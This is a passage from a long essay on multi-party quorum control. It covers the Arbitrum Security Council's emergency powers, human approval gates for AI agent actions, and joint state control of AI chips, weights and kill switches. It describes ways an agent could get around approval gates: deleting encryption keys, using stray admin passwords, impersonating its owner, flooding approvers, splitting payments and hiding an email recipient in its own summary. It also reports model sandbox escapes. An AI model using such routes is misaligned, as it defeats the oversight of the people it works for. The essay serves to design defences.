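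Nobody can prove that they have kept no copy of a key share. Keeping shares in devices that never export them makes copying harder, but the reliable remedy is to create a new key and make every system that checks the old one reject it. A company with one such system can do this easily, but the change is slow for the internet's root zone. Replacing a decryption key also doesn't protect data that someone has already copied. Resharing the existing key therefore suits routine changes among people who trust one another, but the group should replace the key after an expulsion or a suspected theft.

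### The Arbitrum Security Council

Arbitrum One is a blockchain that processes transactions more cheaply than Ethereum and relies on Ethereum for security. Holders of its ARB token govern it through the Arbitrum DAO, with one vote per token. They share the power to change the chain's software with a 12-member Security Council.

According to *The Amended Constitution of the ArbitrumDAO*, the DAO's council uses a 9-of-12 multisignature wallet. In an emergency, any nine members can install any software upgrade or take other necessary action without delay. Routine upgrades also take nine signatures but must then go through waiting periods. Tally, a site where token holders vote, describes an earlier arrangement in which seven members could approve delayed upgrades.

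| Change | Who must approve it | Wait after approval |
|---|---|---|
| Emergency upgrade | 9 of 12 council members | None |
| Routine upgrade by the council | 9 of 12 council members | At least 18 days |
| Constitutional change | A majority of votes cast, with a minimum turnout | At least 18 days |
| New signing key for a council member | That member | At least 18 days |

The minimum turnout for a constitutional change is half of the tokens delegated for voting, but never less than 150 million or more than 450 million. Only votes in favor and abstentions count toward it. Waiting periods give users who object time to withdraw their money, but they also delay useful changes. A member who suspects that someone has stolen their key must wait more than two weeks for a new one, unless nine members treat the matter as an emergency.

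Token holders elect six members each year. Frisson, in *[CONSTITUTIONAL] AIP*, proposed doubling the one-year terms, and voters agreed. A candidate first needs support from at least 0.1% of eligible tokens. The Arbitrum Foundation, which works under Cayman Islands law, then removes anyone who fails its compliance checks. The final vote lasts three weeks, and votes lose weight after the first week, which rewards early voting.

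Under a 9-of-12 rule, no more than three members should come from one organization or group of organizations, because four members can block a decision.

*Arbitrum Governance · Technical Walkthrough* describes a contract that updates the wallet's owners after an election but doesn't change the threshold. This is a good use of a bypass, because outgoing members don't have to approve their own replacement. The bypass also has to work reliably, and Trail of Bits' *Offchain Labs Security Council Update* (2025) describes a flaw that could have put the same person on the list twice and made the replacement of all six members fail.

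### What nine members can do without delay

In April 2026 a thief took about $292 million from Kelp DAO, a project that issues a token backed by ether, and moved part of it to Arbitrum One. The council's report, *Security Council Emergency Action* (2026), explains how the council froze 30,765 ether there. In one step, the council replaced a contract on Ethereum with a version that could send transactions in anyone's name, used that version to move the thief's ether to another address, and restored the original contract. The report dates this to the night of 21 April, but The Block published *Arbitrum freezes $71 million worth of ETH stolen in Kelp DAO exploit* (2026) almost a day earlier.

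*DeFi exploits, on-chain interventions, and the private key*, by the law firm Travers Smith, calls the decision "surprising and perhaps controversial", since the council moved the ether without the thief's private keys. The council could have done the same to any other user.

Releasing the ether took much longer. Aave Labs' *[Constitutional] AIP* (2026) proposed to token holders on 25 April that the money go toward compensating Kelp's users, and the timeline on Goverland, a voting site, was about 49 days. Then Gerstein, a lawyer for people with court judgments against North Korea, served the DAO with a restraining notice authorized by a US federal court. According to the Arbitrum Foundation, the court later allowed the vote and a transfer to Aave's company, on the understanding that the notice would still apply to the money after the transfer.

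The council used the same method on 29 October, after the theft from Binance, to freeze 8,426 ether and 74.6 million ARB. By 2 December, votes to return these assets represented 160.6 million tokens, enough to meet the minimum turnout, according to CoinLab's *Arbitrum DAO vote to give Binance 8,426 ETH, 74.6M ARB hits quorum* (2026). Voting was due to close two days later.

### Does a quorum prevent rule by a few?

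The April freeze started an argument on the DAO's forum. Supporters pointed out that waiting for a vote would have let the thief escape, that the council had acted openly and that token holders would decide what happened to the ether. One called the council a middle path between no emergency powers and an administrator with unlimited ones. The council needs nine signatures to act, so no member can act alone.

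Robby Greenfield supported the freeze but objected that the power was not limited to recovering stolen money. Nine people could change the basic security of a chain holding billions of dollars, and everyone else would learn of it afterwards. Others asked the council to publish criteria for using the power. The constitution requires a "true security emergency", but the wallet checks only signatures, so the nine members who want to act also decide whether there is an emergency.

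Such a council can check power or concentrate it, depending largely on who can appoint and remove its members and whether those members can change the rules that bind them.

Arbitrum does fairly well on appointments because elections are public and voters can replace half the council each year. However, people with more tokens have more votes, and the Foundation can change its compliance policy before each election. Users who hold no ARB have no vote, even though the council can move their money.

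The rules for removing members are less reassuring. Token holders can dismiss a member early if five-sixths of the votes cast are in favor and at least 10% of eligible tokens vote in favor or abstain. Nine council members can also remove a member and choose a replacement to serve until the seat's next election. Nine colluding members could therefore replace the other three with allies and control all twelve seats. If the next election replaced six of the twelve with honest members, the remaining six could not act alone but could still block any council action.

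Formally, only token holders can change the constitution, and they can abolish the council, but the software gives the council more power than these rules suggest. In May 2026 the council fixed a flaw that could have let anyone remove token holders' ability to carry out constitutional changes. Its report for 24 May, also called *Security Council Emergency Action* (2026), noted that the council could have restored that ability. The council could presumably also remove it, and much faster than token holders could abolish the council.

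The council might also influence these decisions by freezing tokens, as it did in October. The ARB it froze amounted to nearly half the minimum turnout for a constitutional vote. The council took those tokens from a thief, but it could take an opponent's votes the same way.

The critics therefore have the stronger case about what the council could do. There is no sign that it has abused its power, and its members risk their reputations and could face court action. Binance's companies have promised to cover council members' legal costs and losses without limit if its assets are released, according to 品傳媒's Taiwanese news report *幣安提案Arbitrum DAO 取回遭凍結8,426枚ETH與ARB* (2026). But reputational and legal pressures mostly work after the council has acted.

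The council for ENS, a system that gives Ethereum accounts readable names, has a narrower power. Any four of its eight members can cancel a harmful proposal from the ENS DAO, but they cannot start anything, according to ENS DAO. Even this power could let them entrench themselves, because someone who captured the whole wallet could expel other signers and cancel every proposal, including one to abolish the council. The designers therefore let anyone end the council's power after two years without its consent, ENS DAO explains.

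Arbitrum could not simply copy this design, because a council that can only cancel proposals could not have frozen the stolen ether or repaired faulty software. But it could narrow the emergency power. For example, nine members might be able to pause the chain or freeze an account for 30 days, while changes to the voting system, the council's membership or the emergency power itself would always require a public vote and a delay. The software would have to enforce those limits and prevent the council from replacing it without the same vote.

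## Can a quorum of people authorize the actions of AI agents?

An AI agent is a program in which a language model acts through tools, for example by sending email, running commands or paying bills. A quorum can control an agent's action only if a gate blocks the action until the quorum approves it, the agent has no other way to cause the same effect, and the agent can't access any key that could produce an approval.

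The hardest part is usually closing every route around the gate. A company might set up its database to accept deletion commands only from the gate, but an agent could get much the same result by deleting the database's encryption key, shortening the company's data retention period, or using an administrator's password left in a file. The company has to put a gate on each of these routes or deny the agent permission to use them, and do the same for the backups.

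The discussion of keys in *Approve What, Exactly?* (Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill, 2026) assumes that an agent can reach everything it controls, including its memory, its tools, the computer it runs on and any chat it can write to. A "reply yes to continue" message in such a chat is weak protection, because the agent writes the question and anyone with access to the chat can answer. The paper cites a test in which an outsider changed their display name to the owner's. The agent mistook the outsider for its owner, deleted its own configuration files and gave the outsider administrative access.

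### From a proposal to a deleted database

Suppose Ann, Ben and Cara run a company's computer systems, and two of them must approve the deletion of any production database that customers depend on. An agent clearing out old servers proposes to delete such a database. The steps below combine a gate that Kodathala and colleagues built for a single approver with checks from EP-QUORUM, a proposal for several approvers.

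1. **Proposal.** The agent sends the gate a command and, optionally, an explanation. It has no password for the database.
2. **Canonical description.** The gate rewrites the command in a fixed format that lists the operation, the exact database, every other setting and an expiry time. It replaces nicknames with real identifiers and rejects settings it doesn't recognize. The same description always gives the same digest.
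3. **Display.** The gate's rules say that this action needs approval, so it sends all three people a description generated from the canonical version. If the agent's explanation appears at all, it is in a box marked as untrusted.
4. **Approval.** Ann and Cara each sign the digest with a key on their own device.
5. **Verification.** The gate checks that both signatures are valid and cover this digest. It also checks that the signers are on the list for this kind of action, are different people with different keys, and did not request the action themselves. Their stated signing times must be no more than 15 minutes apart.
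6. **Single-use execution.** The gate marks the approval as used and runs the command it stored in step 2. If the agent now submits a different command with the same approval, nothing happens.

Running the stored command prevents the agent from getting approval to delete a test database and then deleting the real one. If the deletion fails halfway, Ann and Cara have to approve it again, which is safer than letting one approval work twice.

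Ann can't tell from the command alone whether customers still use the database or whether a backup exists. The gate should get those facts from the database system rather than from the agent, which could be mistaken or lying. Ann also has to trust the page that shows her the description, because the keys built into phones sign a digest without showing her what she is signing. The thieves who stole from Bybit exploited this weakness.

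### Two proposals from 2026

*Multi-Party Quorum Authorization for High-Risk Agent Actions (EP-QUORUM)* (Schrock, 2026) sets out the multi-person checks in detail. It is an Internet-Draft, a working paper that anyone can submit to the IETF, which develops internet standards. This draft is an individual submission, not a standard, and its current version expires on 10 March 2027.

EP-QUORUM uses separate signatures instead of a threshold signature, so the record shows whose keys signed the approval. An approver can also sign a refusal, which leaves evidence that someone objected. A policy that sets a fixed order can also require each approver to sign a digest of the previous person's complete approval, including the signature. In earlier versions, the digest covered only the unsigned part of the approval, so someone could have prepared all the approvals in advance and collected the signatures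 in reverse order. Schrock does not claim a formal proof of the new method, and the three programs that test it come from the same team.

The draft forbids developers from claiming that a quorum is collusion-proof. They also may not present recovering a secret from m shares as this kind of approval, because combining shares doesn't show that anyone reviewed the action. The draft suggests showing each approver the earlier decisions, which makes it harder to give approvers conflicting accounts but may encourage later approvers to defer to the first.

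Agents often hand work to other agents, and the last one in the chain may be unable to verify that a person authorized the task. *HDP* (Dalugoda, 2026) addresses this with a Human Delegation Provenance (HDP) token, which names the person and describes what they authorized. Each agent adds a signed entry about its own step, and anyone with the issuer's public key can check the chain offline. Two people can authorize a task jointly by issuing linked tokens.

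HDP, which is also an Internet-Draft, only keeps a record, so other software has to decide whether an action fits what the person authorized. Version 0.1 signs every entry with the issuer's key, so an entry can't prove which agent wrote it. If the agents hold that key to add entries, any of them could forge an authorization. HDP could help an investigator trace a deletion back to a person, but the company would still need a gate to prevent the deletion.

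### How well do existing approval systems work?

Kodathala and colleagues audited ten agent runtimes, the software that runs agents and connects them to tools. They tested nine and reviewed the code of the tenth. One of the ten had no approval feature, and two had more than one, so the table counts features instead of runtimes.

| Question | Features measured | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Can someone change the action after approval? | 8 | Yes in four, only by altering stored data in one, no in three |
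| Can one approval run an action twice? | 7 | Yes in five, if someone restores an earlier state of the agent's run |
| Does the runtime limit the number of pending requests? | 7 | No in all seven |

By their reading, none of the runtimes produces an approval record that an outsider could verify. These results describe the features as documented, and a careful developer could close several of the gaps. Still, a company that only turns on its runtime's approval step shouldn't assume that the step works as a gate.

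In *Who Speaks, Who Authorizes, Who Acts?*, Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied what AI models do when an action needs signatures. They gave the models true and false claims, such as "the expense is approved", and let them request the payment, seek confirmation or do nothing. One experiment, with 7,440 model calls, varied the approval rule and the number of dishonest signers. It produced usable results for two models, Claude Sonnet 5 and Nemotron 3 Super.

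In several settings, Nemotron requested the action 40% to 50% of the time even though there were too few dishonest signers to make a valid proof of a false claim. The threshold limits which proofs anyone can build, not what the model attempts. Claude had the opposite problem. Under a 2-of-3 rule, it took the action in only 0.8% of cases where the claim was true. An approval route that an agent hardly ever uses is safe but not much help, and staff may be tempted to let the agent bypass it.

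In a separate experiment with invalid proofs, Nemotron requested the action in 52% of trials and Llama 4 Maverick in 54%, while GPT-5.4 and Claude almost never did. The gate blocked all of these requests, which its design guaranteed because it rejected every invalid proof and the models had no other route. In another test, enough dishonest signers to form a quorum vouched for a false claim, and the action went through every time because the gate could check the signatures but not whether the claim was true.

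Fernandez (2026), in *Identity-Bound Governance Under Execution Uncertainty*, tested a program that counts approvals from up to three signers. He ran seven scenarios with 1,000 events each, including missing signatures, a forged signature and one signer counted twice. The program gave the right answer all 7,000 times, which confirms that it counts signatures correctly. But the signers were just keys, so the test doesn't show how well people would judge a proposal. Fernandez also excludes stolen keys from the scope of his design.

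Another of his tests shows why approvals must be single-use. He submitted the same valid approval 1,000 times. A gate that checked only whether the approval was recent accepted it every time, while one that kept a record of used approvals accepted it once.

### What if the agent can attack the signers?

An m-of-n rule protects best when stealing each key takes a separate effort, but a capable AI system could carry out those efforts cheaply and all at once. *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), from the UK government's AI Security Institute, describes a simulated company network that had passed a security design review and contained no deliberately planted way in. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra broke into it in all 12 attempts without human help, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026). The fastest attempt took a little over five hours and used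 about $50 of computing.

The researchers had turned off the model's safeguards, nobody was defending the network, and a setup error gave the model a head start. The result doesn't show that the model could break into a well-defended company. But *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the result led the UK's National Cyber Security Centre to tell organizations to reassess their resilience.

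A model that can break into systems won't necessarily do so unprompted. Anthropic tests whether its models use credentials or files from outside their sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain them. Kovacs (2026), in *Anthropic Rolls Out Mythos 5.2 With Improved Bug Hunting, Fewer Sandbox Escapes*, reports that Anthropic's newest model did this less often than earlier ones. That is encouraging, but the model still did it sometimes, and a company may run an agent thousands of times a day.

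The earlier calculations assumed a 5% chance that an attacker controls any given key holder. If a capable agent raised that chance to 30%, the risk that it controls a quorum would rise from 0.73% to 22% under a 2-of-3 rule. Under a 5-of-7 rule, the risk would rise from 0.0006% to 2.9%, almost 5,000 times higher. The real risk could be higher still, because these figures assume that the holders fail independently, and an agent that finds one flaw in a common phone could use it against every holder who has that phone.

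An agent that works inside a company may also know who the signers are, when they are busy and how their colleagues write. It could send each signer a different, persuasive reason to approve.

The company can make these attacks harder by giving signers dedicated devices from different makers, keeping those devices off its own network, choosing some signers from outside the company and stopping the agent from contacting any signer except through the gate. Kodathala and colleagues found that approving on a separate phone gave no measurable benefit over a trusted display on the agent's own computer. However, none of their experiments let the attacker take over that display, which a capable agent might do.

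Adding signers, say by moving from a 2-of-3 rule to 5-of-7, doesn't stop an agent that can break into the gate or find a forgotten administrator's password. Against a capable agent, a company that already has a reasonable threshold should probably secure the gate and close other routes before it recruits more signers.

### Which actions merit a quorum?

Careful review takes time, so Schrock requires quorums to be limited to rare, high-consequence actions. If agents proposed 1,000 actions a day and two people spent five minutes on each, the company would need about 21 full-time reviewers. At five actions a day, the same review would take less than an hour of staff time. Schrock also warns that adding approvers can make review worse, because nobody in a large group feels that the decision is theirs.

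An agent can also exploit tired approvers by flooding them with requests. Kodathala and colleagues simulated this, using a program with assumed error rates as the approver. Flooding always succeeded when the approval gate had no limits, and still succeeded 45% to 60% of the time when the gate capped pending requests and locked out agents after repeated refusals. Because the approver was simulated, these figures don't measure how real people behave.

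*A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* sorts actions by whether they can be undone and how much damage they could do. The gate blocks some outright, allows low-risk ones automatically and sends the rest to a person, as *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) describes. A company could extend this to decide how many people to ask:

| Action | Can it be undone? | Possible damage | Approval |
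|---|---|---|---|
| Restart a test server | Yes | Small | None |
| Refund a customer $50 | Usually | Small | None, until refunds reach a daily limit |
| Delete a test database | No | Small | One person |
| Delete a production database | No | Severe | Two of three, plus a delay |
| Send customer records to another company | No | Severe | Two of three |
| Change the gate's rules | Yes, if someone notices | Severe | A larger quorum, plus a delay |
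| Stop the agent | Yes | Usually small | Any one person |

The agent must not be able to influence this sorting. *AuthGuard-R* (Chepuri and Srivastava, 2026), a design for robots controlled by language models, bases the number of approvals an action needs on a risk score that the model cannot lower, and requires a quorum for the most hazardous actions.

For routine work, people can approve limits in advance instead of each action. The agent acts freely within these limits and asks before exceeding them. *Toward a Science of Intent* (2026) calls such limits a "delegation envelope" and points out that institutions already delegate authority this way. Chepuri and Srivastava's robots, for instance, carry a signed mission that lists the permitted objects, places and times. If a robot is delivering medicine to Station 101 and sees a sign directing it to Station 103, the gate rejects the change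 even though the new route is physically safe. Of 240 attempts to mislead two models, 109 succeeded, but the gate stopped every resulting action.

Spending limits work similarly. In its sample setup for a cautious trading agent, *Autonomous Agents on Blockchains* (2026) combines a 2-of-3 wallet with limits of $10,000 per transaction and $50,000 per day. The daily limit matters because an agent can split a large payment into small ones. In Kodathala and colleagues' tests, splitting always got past a gate that checked each payment separately, and adding a check on the total stopped it every time.

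How well an envelope limits an agent depends on its wording. A program can reliably check a recipient or an amount, but not whether an action follows a rule such as "delete only data that nobody needs". People may also approve a rule without foreseeing everything it allows. It is therefore best to keep envelopes narrow, give them expiry dates and review what agents have done within them.

Some urgent actions can't wait for two people to approve them. An agent that detects an intruder may need to disconnect a server within seconds, and the company can allow this in advance because someone can reconnect the server later. A delay can make other actions reversible. After Ann and Cara approve the deletion, the gate could take the database offline for a week before erasing it. The company would pay for an extra week of storage, but it could restore the database within minutes if customers complained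 or Ben objected.

### When approvers rely on AI summaries

Ann can understand a request to delete one database. If an agent proposes replacing 40,000 lines of code, she can't read them all, so she will probably ask an AI system for a summary. If Ben and Cara read the same summary, one mistake in it can mislead all three.

Kodathala and colleagues tested how much it matters who writes the description. They asked 15 language models from nine vendors to approve or refuse requests, 23 of which contained an attack. The models caught 30% of the attacks when they saw only the agent's own description, and 98% when they saw one that the gate had generated from the actual command. They also refused 16% of harmless requests, mostly because the researchers had used placeholder text. Without it, the rate would have been about 2%.

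In one attack, the agent emailed a report to the user's boss as instructed but secretly copied it to an outsider. All 15 models approved the email when shown the agent's description, which left out the outsider, and all 15 refused it when shown the gate's version, which listed both recipients. A quorum of AI reviewers relying on the agent's description would have approved the attack even under a 15-of-15 rule, because the models, though from different companies, had all received the same false information.

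*Semantic Quorum Assurance* (2026) proposes choosing AI reviewers whose errors are not closely correlated, with stricter limits for riskier actions. This is sensible, but the email test suggests that independent information matters at least as much as different models. Each reviewer should receive the actual command or code from the gate instead of the agent's account of it. Ann, Ben and Cara could then each use a different model to summarize it and investigate any disagreement between the summaries before signing.

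Independent summaries will be most reliable when the effect follows directly from the command, as with a payment or a deletion. They are less reliable for large software changes, where several good models may miss the same subtle flaw. Two signatures on 40,000 lines of code would mainly show that two people accepted the risk. The company would do better to have the agent divide the change into parts that people can test, and to release each part to a few customers first, so that it can undo mistakes before they reach everyone.

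## Can independent parties jointly control AI models and chips?

A quorum can control an agent's actions only while the company running the agent leaves the gate in place. That company usually owns the gate, the model and the chips, so it could remove the gate or run another copy of the model without one. Regulators or foreign governments that want lasting influence therefore need some control over something the company can't do without. Researchers have proposed sharing control of the chips, of the model's weights (the numbers produced by training that make up the model) and of the power to switch everything off. Chips look the most promising, because a chip can check that enough parties have signed before it changes its rules. But the hardware would have to resist tampering better than today's does.

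### Chips that obey a quorum

*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes flexHEG, a design that seals each AI chip in a tamper-proof enclosure with a second, simpler processor. This second chip, the guarantee processor, sits between the AI chip and everything outside it, so it can inspect, encrypt or block what passes through. If someone breaks into the enclosure, the device erases its secrets and can also permanently disable the AI chip by blowing many microscopic fuses.

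An owner could use the guarantee processor just to prove claims to others, for example that a training run stayed below an agreed amount of computing, without revealing how the model works. The processor could also enforce rules, such as a ban on joining a very large training run until several governments had approved it.

The governments would not hold pieces of the chip or of its keys. They would share the power to change its rules, and each would have an ordinary signing key of its own. Petrie and Aarne (2025), in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, give an algorithm for checking an update. Suppose seven governments use a 5-of-7 rule and the chip stores their names and public keys:

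1. The chip computes the digest of the update and starts an empty list of valid signers.
2. It takes the signatures one at a time, skipping any from a name that it doesn't recognize or has already counted.
3. It checks each remaining signature against the digest, using that government's public key, and adds the name to the list if the signature is valid.
4. It accepts the update as soon as the list has five names. If the signatures run out first, it rejects the update.

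This is a multisignature that the chip enforces. The algorithm counts names instead of keys, so a government that registered one key under two names would get two votes. It also doesn't check how old an update is. Petrie and Aarne want the processor to have rollback protection as well, which stops a device from returning to an earlier version.

An update can change the list of signers, the threshold or the algorithm. Five of the seven governments could therefore sign an update that removed the other two and lowered the threshold to three. Petrie and Aarne suggest requiring more signatures for some updates. For example, replacing the whole system might require a supermajority, while adjusting a number within a fixed range might require a smaller majority. Changes to the list of signers should require the larger number of signatures.

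The owner of a chip could also avoid a new rule by not installing it. To prevent this, the chip could stop working unless it regularly received a license that stated the oldest version it was allowed to run. If licenses lasted three months, an owner could ignore a new rule for up to three months. Shorter licenses would reduce this delay but make more work for data centers.

### What could defeat the chips

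Petrie and Aarne think that attackers working for a state can probably get past today's best enclosures. An enclosure for AI chips is also harder to design than one for an HSM, because it must release up to 1,200 watts of heat per chip. Building the guarantee processor into new chips and waiting for older ones to become obsolete would take roughly four to eight years from when a manufacturer started work. Adding it to existing chips might take two to four years if it proved easy.

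Rival states would also worry about hidden backdoors. In *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, Aarne and Petrie (2025) suggest using two guarantee processors, each made by a different bloc, and locking the device if their outputs differ. A backdoor in one processor would then not be enough to break the rules, though a fault in either could stop the chip.

They would also have inspectors take apart a random sample of finished devices, perhaps one in every 1,000. If someone had tampered with 1,000 devices, the inspectors would have about a 63% chance of finding at least one. That might deter a state from secretly preparing enough chips for a large training run. But a single altered device would have only a 0.1% chance of being sampled, and Aarne and Petrie warn that one may be enough to steal a model.

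Even a perfectly secure chip can enforce only rules about the computation itself. Petrie and colleagues point out that a chip used to search software for security flaws can't detect whether its user wants to repair them or exploit them. The rules also don't apply to chips without a guarantee processor, so governments would have to track those in other ways.

### Signed rules outside the chip

Enforceable rules are easier to write when an AI system controls a physical machine. *Governable AI* (Wang, Liang and colleagues, 2025) uses a self-driving car as its main example. The AI can send steering and braking commands only to a separate controller, which replaces any command that breaks the rules with a safe one. If the AI commands too sharp a turn for the car's speed, for instance, the controller reduces the steering angle to the maximum allowed.

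To change these rules, an official signs the new rules at an offline terminal with a key stored on a USB device, and the controller loads them only if the signature is valid. Wang and colleagues say the controller could require signatures from any m of n officials, but they treat this as optional and did not test it. In flexHEG, the quorum and the ability to change its members are both central to the design.

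Wang and colleagues prove that even an infinitely intelligent AI could not get an unacceptable command past the controller. The proof assumes that the AI cannot attack the hardware physically and that people have written adequate rules. FlexHEG's designers have to deal with both physical attacks and inadequate rules, because the owner of the chips may be the attacker and the rules concern technology that is still changing.

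The experiments in *Governable AI* were small. GPT-4o-mini, an older OpenAI model, planned routes on simple maps. On a seven-by-seven grid, it succeeded in 10% of trials on its own and in 100% with the controller, which sent back each illegal move until the model chose a legal one. In other tests, the system rejected altered rules and blocked a program that tried to bypass the controller. Checks like these work well for a rule such as "stay on the road", but nobody has an equally clear rule for which AI models are safe to train.

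### Dividing the weights between states

Governments could try to share control of a finished model. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) describes a project to build AGI, which it defines as AI that can do essentially all economically useful tasks more cheaply than people. The nine founding members would be the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. If technically feasible, each founder would hold part of the encrypted weights, and decrypting them would require two-thirds of the founders, or six of the nine. The aim is to stop the United States, which would host half of the project's computing, from taking the model for itself.

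The newsletter version, Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI*, suggests using Shamir's secret sharing. The founders would probably want to divide the decryption key rather than the model itself, because each share in Shamir's scheme is as long as the secret. Nine shares of a two-terabyte model would take 18 terabytes, whereas a key is a few dozen bytes. Every founder could then store a copy of the encrypted model and one share of the key.

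The 6-of-9 rule does not match the project's voting rules. The United States would have 52% of the votes, and deploying a model would require two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders. The other members could not approve a deployment without the United States, but any six of the other founders could decrypt the model without it. The project could make the American share necessary for decryption, but the United States could then lock out all the other members.

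A more basic limit is that once a data center has loaded the decrypted weights into its chips' memory, the model can answer any number of requests without the key holders, as an unsealed OpenBao server can. A popular model may run on thousands of chips at once, and anyone who copies its weights can use the copy elsewhere. The copy would keep working even if the founders changed the key or refused all further approvals.

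FlexHEG chips could reduce this risk by decrypting the weights only inside approved enclosures. The quorum would then decide which chips may run the model. But every enclosure would contain the same weights, so an attacker would only have to break into the weakest one.

### Splitting a model into working parts

Another approach is to split the model between parties so that none of them ever holds all of it. Martic, Leike and colleagues (2018) at the AI company DeepMind studied this in *Scaling shared model governance via model splitting*. A neural network processes data in layers, each passing its results to the next. Suppose Alice keeps the first layer and Bob keeps the rest. Alice runs the data through her layer and sends the results to Bob, who completes the calculation. During training, Bob also sends back the corrections that Alice needs to adjust her layer. Neither can use or train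 the model without the other, and splitting adds little computation.

However, Bob's part reveals far more than a Shamir share would. He might be able to rebuild Alice's layer by replacing it with random numbers and retraining the model. Martic and colleagues measured how much training this takes as a fraction of the original amount. A result of 0.1 would mean Bob could replace Alice's part of a $1 billion model for about $100 million. They assumed the attacker had everything else, including the training data.

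They tested image classifiers and game-playing agents by erasing one part of each trained network and retraining it. The difficulty of rebuilding a network depended little on the number of missing parameters and more on which part was missing and what kind of layer it was, so Alice could not protect herself just by keeping a larger piece. The game-playing agents were harder to rebuild than the image classifiers, partly because the attacker lacked the experience that the trained agent had gathered.

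Networks with residual connections, which let data skip past a layer, were easier to rebuild than networks without them. Today's language models use such connections, so they may also be easier to rebuild after being split, although the study did not test them. The results also give only an upper limit on how much retraining an attacker needs, because a cleverer attacker might find a faster method. Splitting therefore makes theft more expensive at best. It also gives every party a veto, since the model needs all its parts to run.

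### Running a model on shares

Multi-party computation (MPC) avoids this leak by dividing every number in the model into shares that reveal nothing on their own. The parties calculate with their shares and combine only the final answer, much as signers do in a threshold signature. Every use of the model then requires their participation, which is the purpose of a quorum.

Language models run slowly under multiparty computation (MPC). They produce text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. *From Models to Services* (2026) reports that a three-party system called PUMA took about five minutes to produce each token with a model of 7 billion parameters. At that rate, a 300-token answer, a few paragraphs long, would take about 25 hours. Matrix multiplication, which makes up most of the computation in an ordinary model, is relatively fast under MPC. Most of the delay comes from other steps,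 such as turning scores into proportions, which require the parties to exchange many rounds of messages.

*A Graph-Based Analysis of Comparability, Scale, and Attribution in Private Transformer Inference* (Das, Azad and Saxena, 2026) reviewed 62 systems that use MPC or related cryptography. The largest model any of them had run had about 13 billion parameters, while the biggest commercial models have more than a trillion. The paper estimates that a model with 70 billion parameters would need minutes to hours for each token, plus terabytes of communication to set up. It also found that only one of the 1,891 pairs of systems was directly comparable, so it is hard to tell how fast the field is improving.

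Most of these systems also assume that every party follows the protocol, although it may try to learn the others' secrets. Rival governments might cheat, and preventing that takes more computation. Secure enclaves are much faster. *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (2026) cites tests in which they slowed a model by less than 7%. But an enclave puts the whole model in one place and makes everyone depend on the enclave's manufacturer. For now, governments could use MPC to share control of a small model that they consult occasionally, but not of a leading model with millions of users.

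### Who can stop a model, and who can restart it?

Stopping a model is technically much easier than dividing it. Forethought would give the leaders of every founding country access to kill switches in the project's data centers, so that the other countries could respond if the United States seized the centers. If any one of the nine founders can use the switches alone, the rule for halting is 1-of-9. Even if each founder independently had only a 5% chance of halting the project without good reason in a given year, the chance of at least one such halt that year would be 37%.

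A mistaken halt does less harm if a quorum can reverse it. If any one of nine founding countries can stop the data centers, but restarting them takes six, a single worried country could force a pause but would need three others to refuse a restart to make it last. An irreversible halt, such as a switch that physically destroys the chips, should need more than one signature.

Forethought doubts that the United States would accept kill switches. Its newsletter version mentions a milder alternative, in which each founder owns a fraction of the chips and can destroy only its own. This would be easier to agree on, but a country that broke the agreement would keep all the chips it owned. Neither kind of switch can stop a stolen copy of a model from running elsewhere, and a government that seized a data center might disconnect the switch before anyone used it.

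AI companies already have internal controls. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) describes a central system that can stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of a halt order. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) lists two-party authorization for access to its model weights. These controls help protect against accidents and lone thieves, but neither document shows that anyone outside the company holds a key. Two employees who answer to the same chief executive may count as only one independent party. An outside body would have real power only if the company could not restart the model or decrypt its weights without that body's signature.

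### Deadlock between states

FlexHEG could make stopping the default. In Aarne and Petrie's basic plan, a few major states or blocs act as approvers, and all of them must sign any change to the rules. Each set of rules expires after a fixed time, such as three months, and chips without current rules shut down. If the approvers cannot agree on new rules, a smaller number of them can extend the old ones. With three approvers, that number determines who has the power to stop the chips during a dispute:

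| Signatures needed to extend the old rules | Fewest approvers who can shut down the chips by refusing | Fewest who can keep the old rules in force |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 1 | 3 |

If one signature is enough, a state could agree to stricter rules and then secretly extend the old ones for its own data centers. Aarne and Petrie suggest keeping each approver's key in a device that numbers everything it signs and refuses to sign conflicting extensions. If all three states must sign, any one could demand concessions in return for keeping everyone's chips running. Requiring two signatures seems the best compromise, though two states could still pressure the third.

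Some people may see a veto as an advantage. Aarne and Petrie give the argument that advanced AI could endanger everyone, so its development should continue only while all the major powers consent. They think this would be more practical if a veto stopped only the chips used for AI research, not those running hospitals or power grids. But a new safety rule would also need everyone's consent, so the approver most willing to take risks would in effect set the standard for all.

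Replacing the veto with an m-of-n vote would make safety rules easier to pass. But any state without enough votes to block a change would have to trust the others not to misuse their majority, for example by slowing down a type of chip that mainly one country uses. Aarne and Petrie therefore expect powerful states to insist on a veto.

### When bad rules become permanent

Supporters value binding rules because no state can suddenly abandon them. A weaker country could rely on a promise about AI for years, even after a change of government in a stronger one. But this permanence is dangerous if the rules are bad or stop working. Aarne and Petrie's most worrying case is a state that secretly learns to disable the guarantee processors on its own chips, freeing itself from the rules, and then vetoes every change, which keeps the rules in force for everyone else.

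The approvers could limit the damage by guaranteeing a minimum that no later rule could take away, such as the right to run any program on a small group of chips. This would protect ordinary users from censorship, but if someone found a security flaw in the guaranteed minimum, the approvers could not repair it without the users' cooperation. Another option is to allow rules only to become looser. Owners would then have no reason to fear future updates, but governments could not tighten the rules in response to a newly discovered danger.

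Views also differ on whether states would ever accept such a system. Petrie and colleagues are confident that some version of flexHEG is technically possible, partly because companies are already developing similar hardware to protect their models from theft. Forethought argues that governments would accept unusual demands if they believed AGI was close and feared that another country would get it first. But the proposal's author has since become more hesitant about an international project, partly because the author now thinks ordinary commercial incentives are more likely to make AI systems behave as intended.

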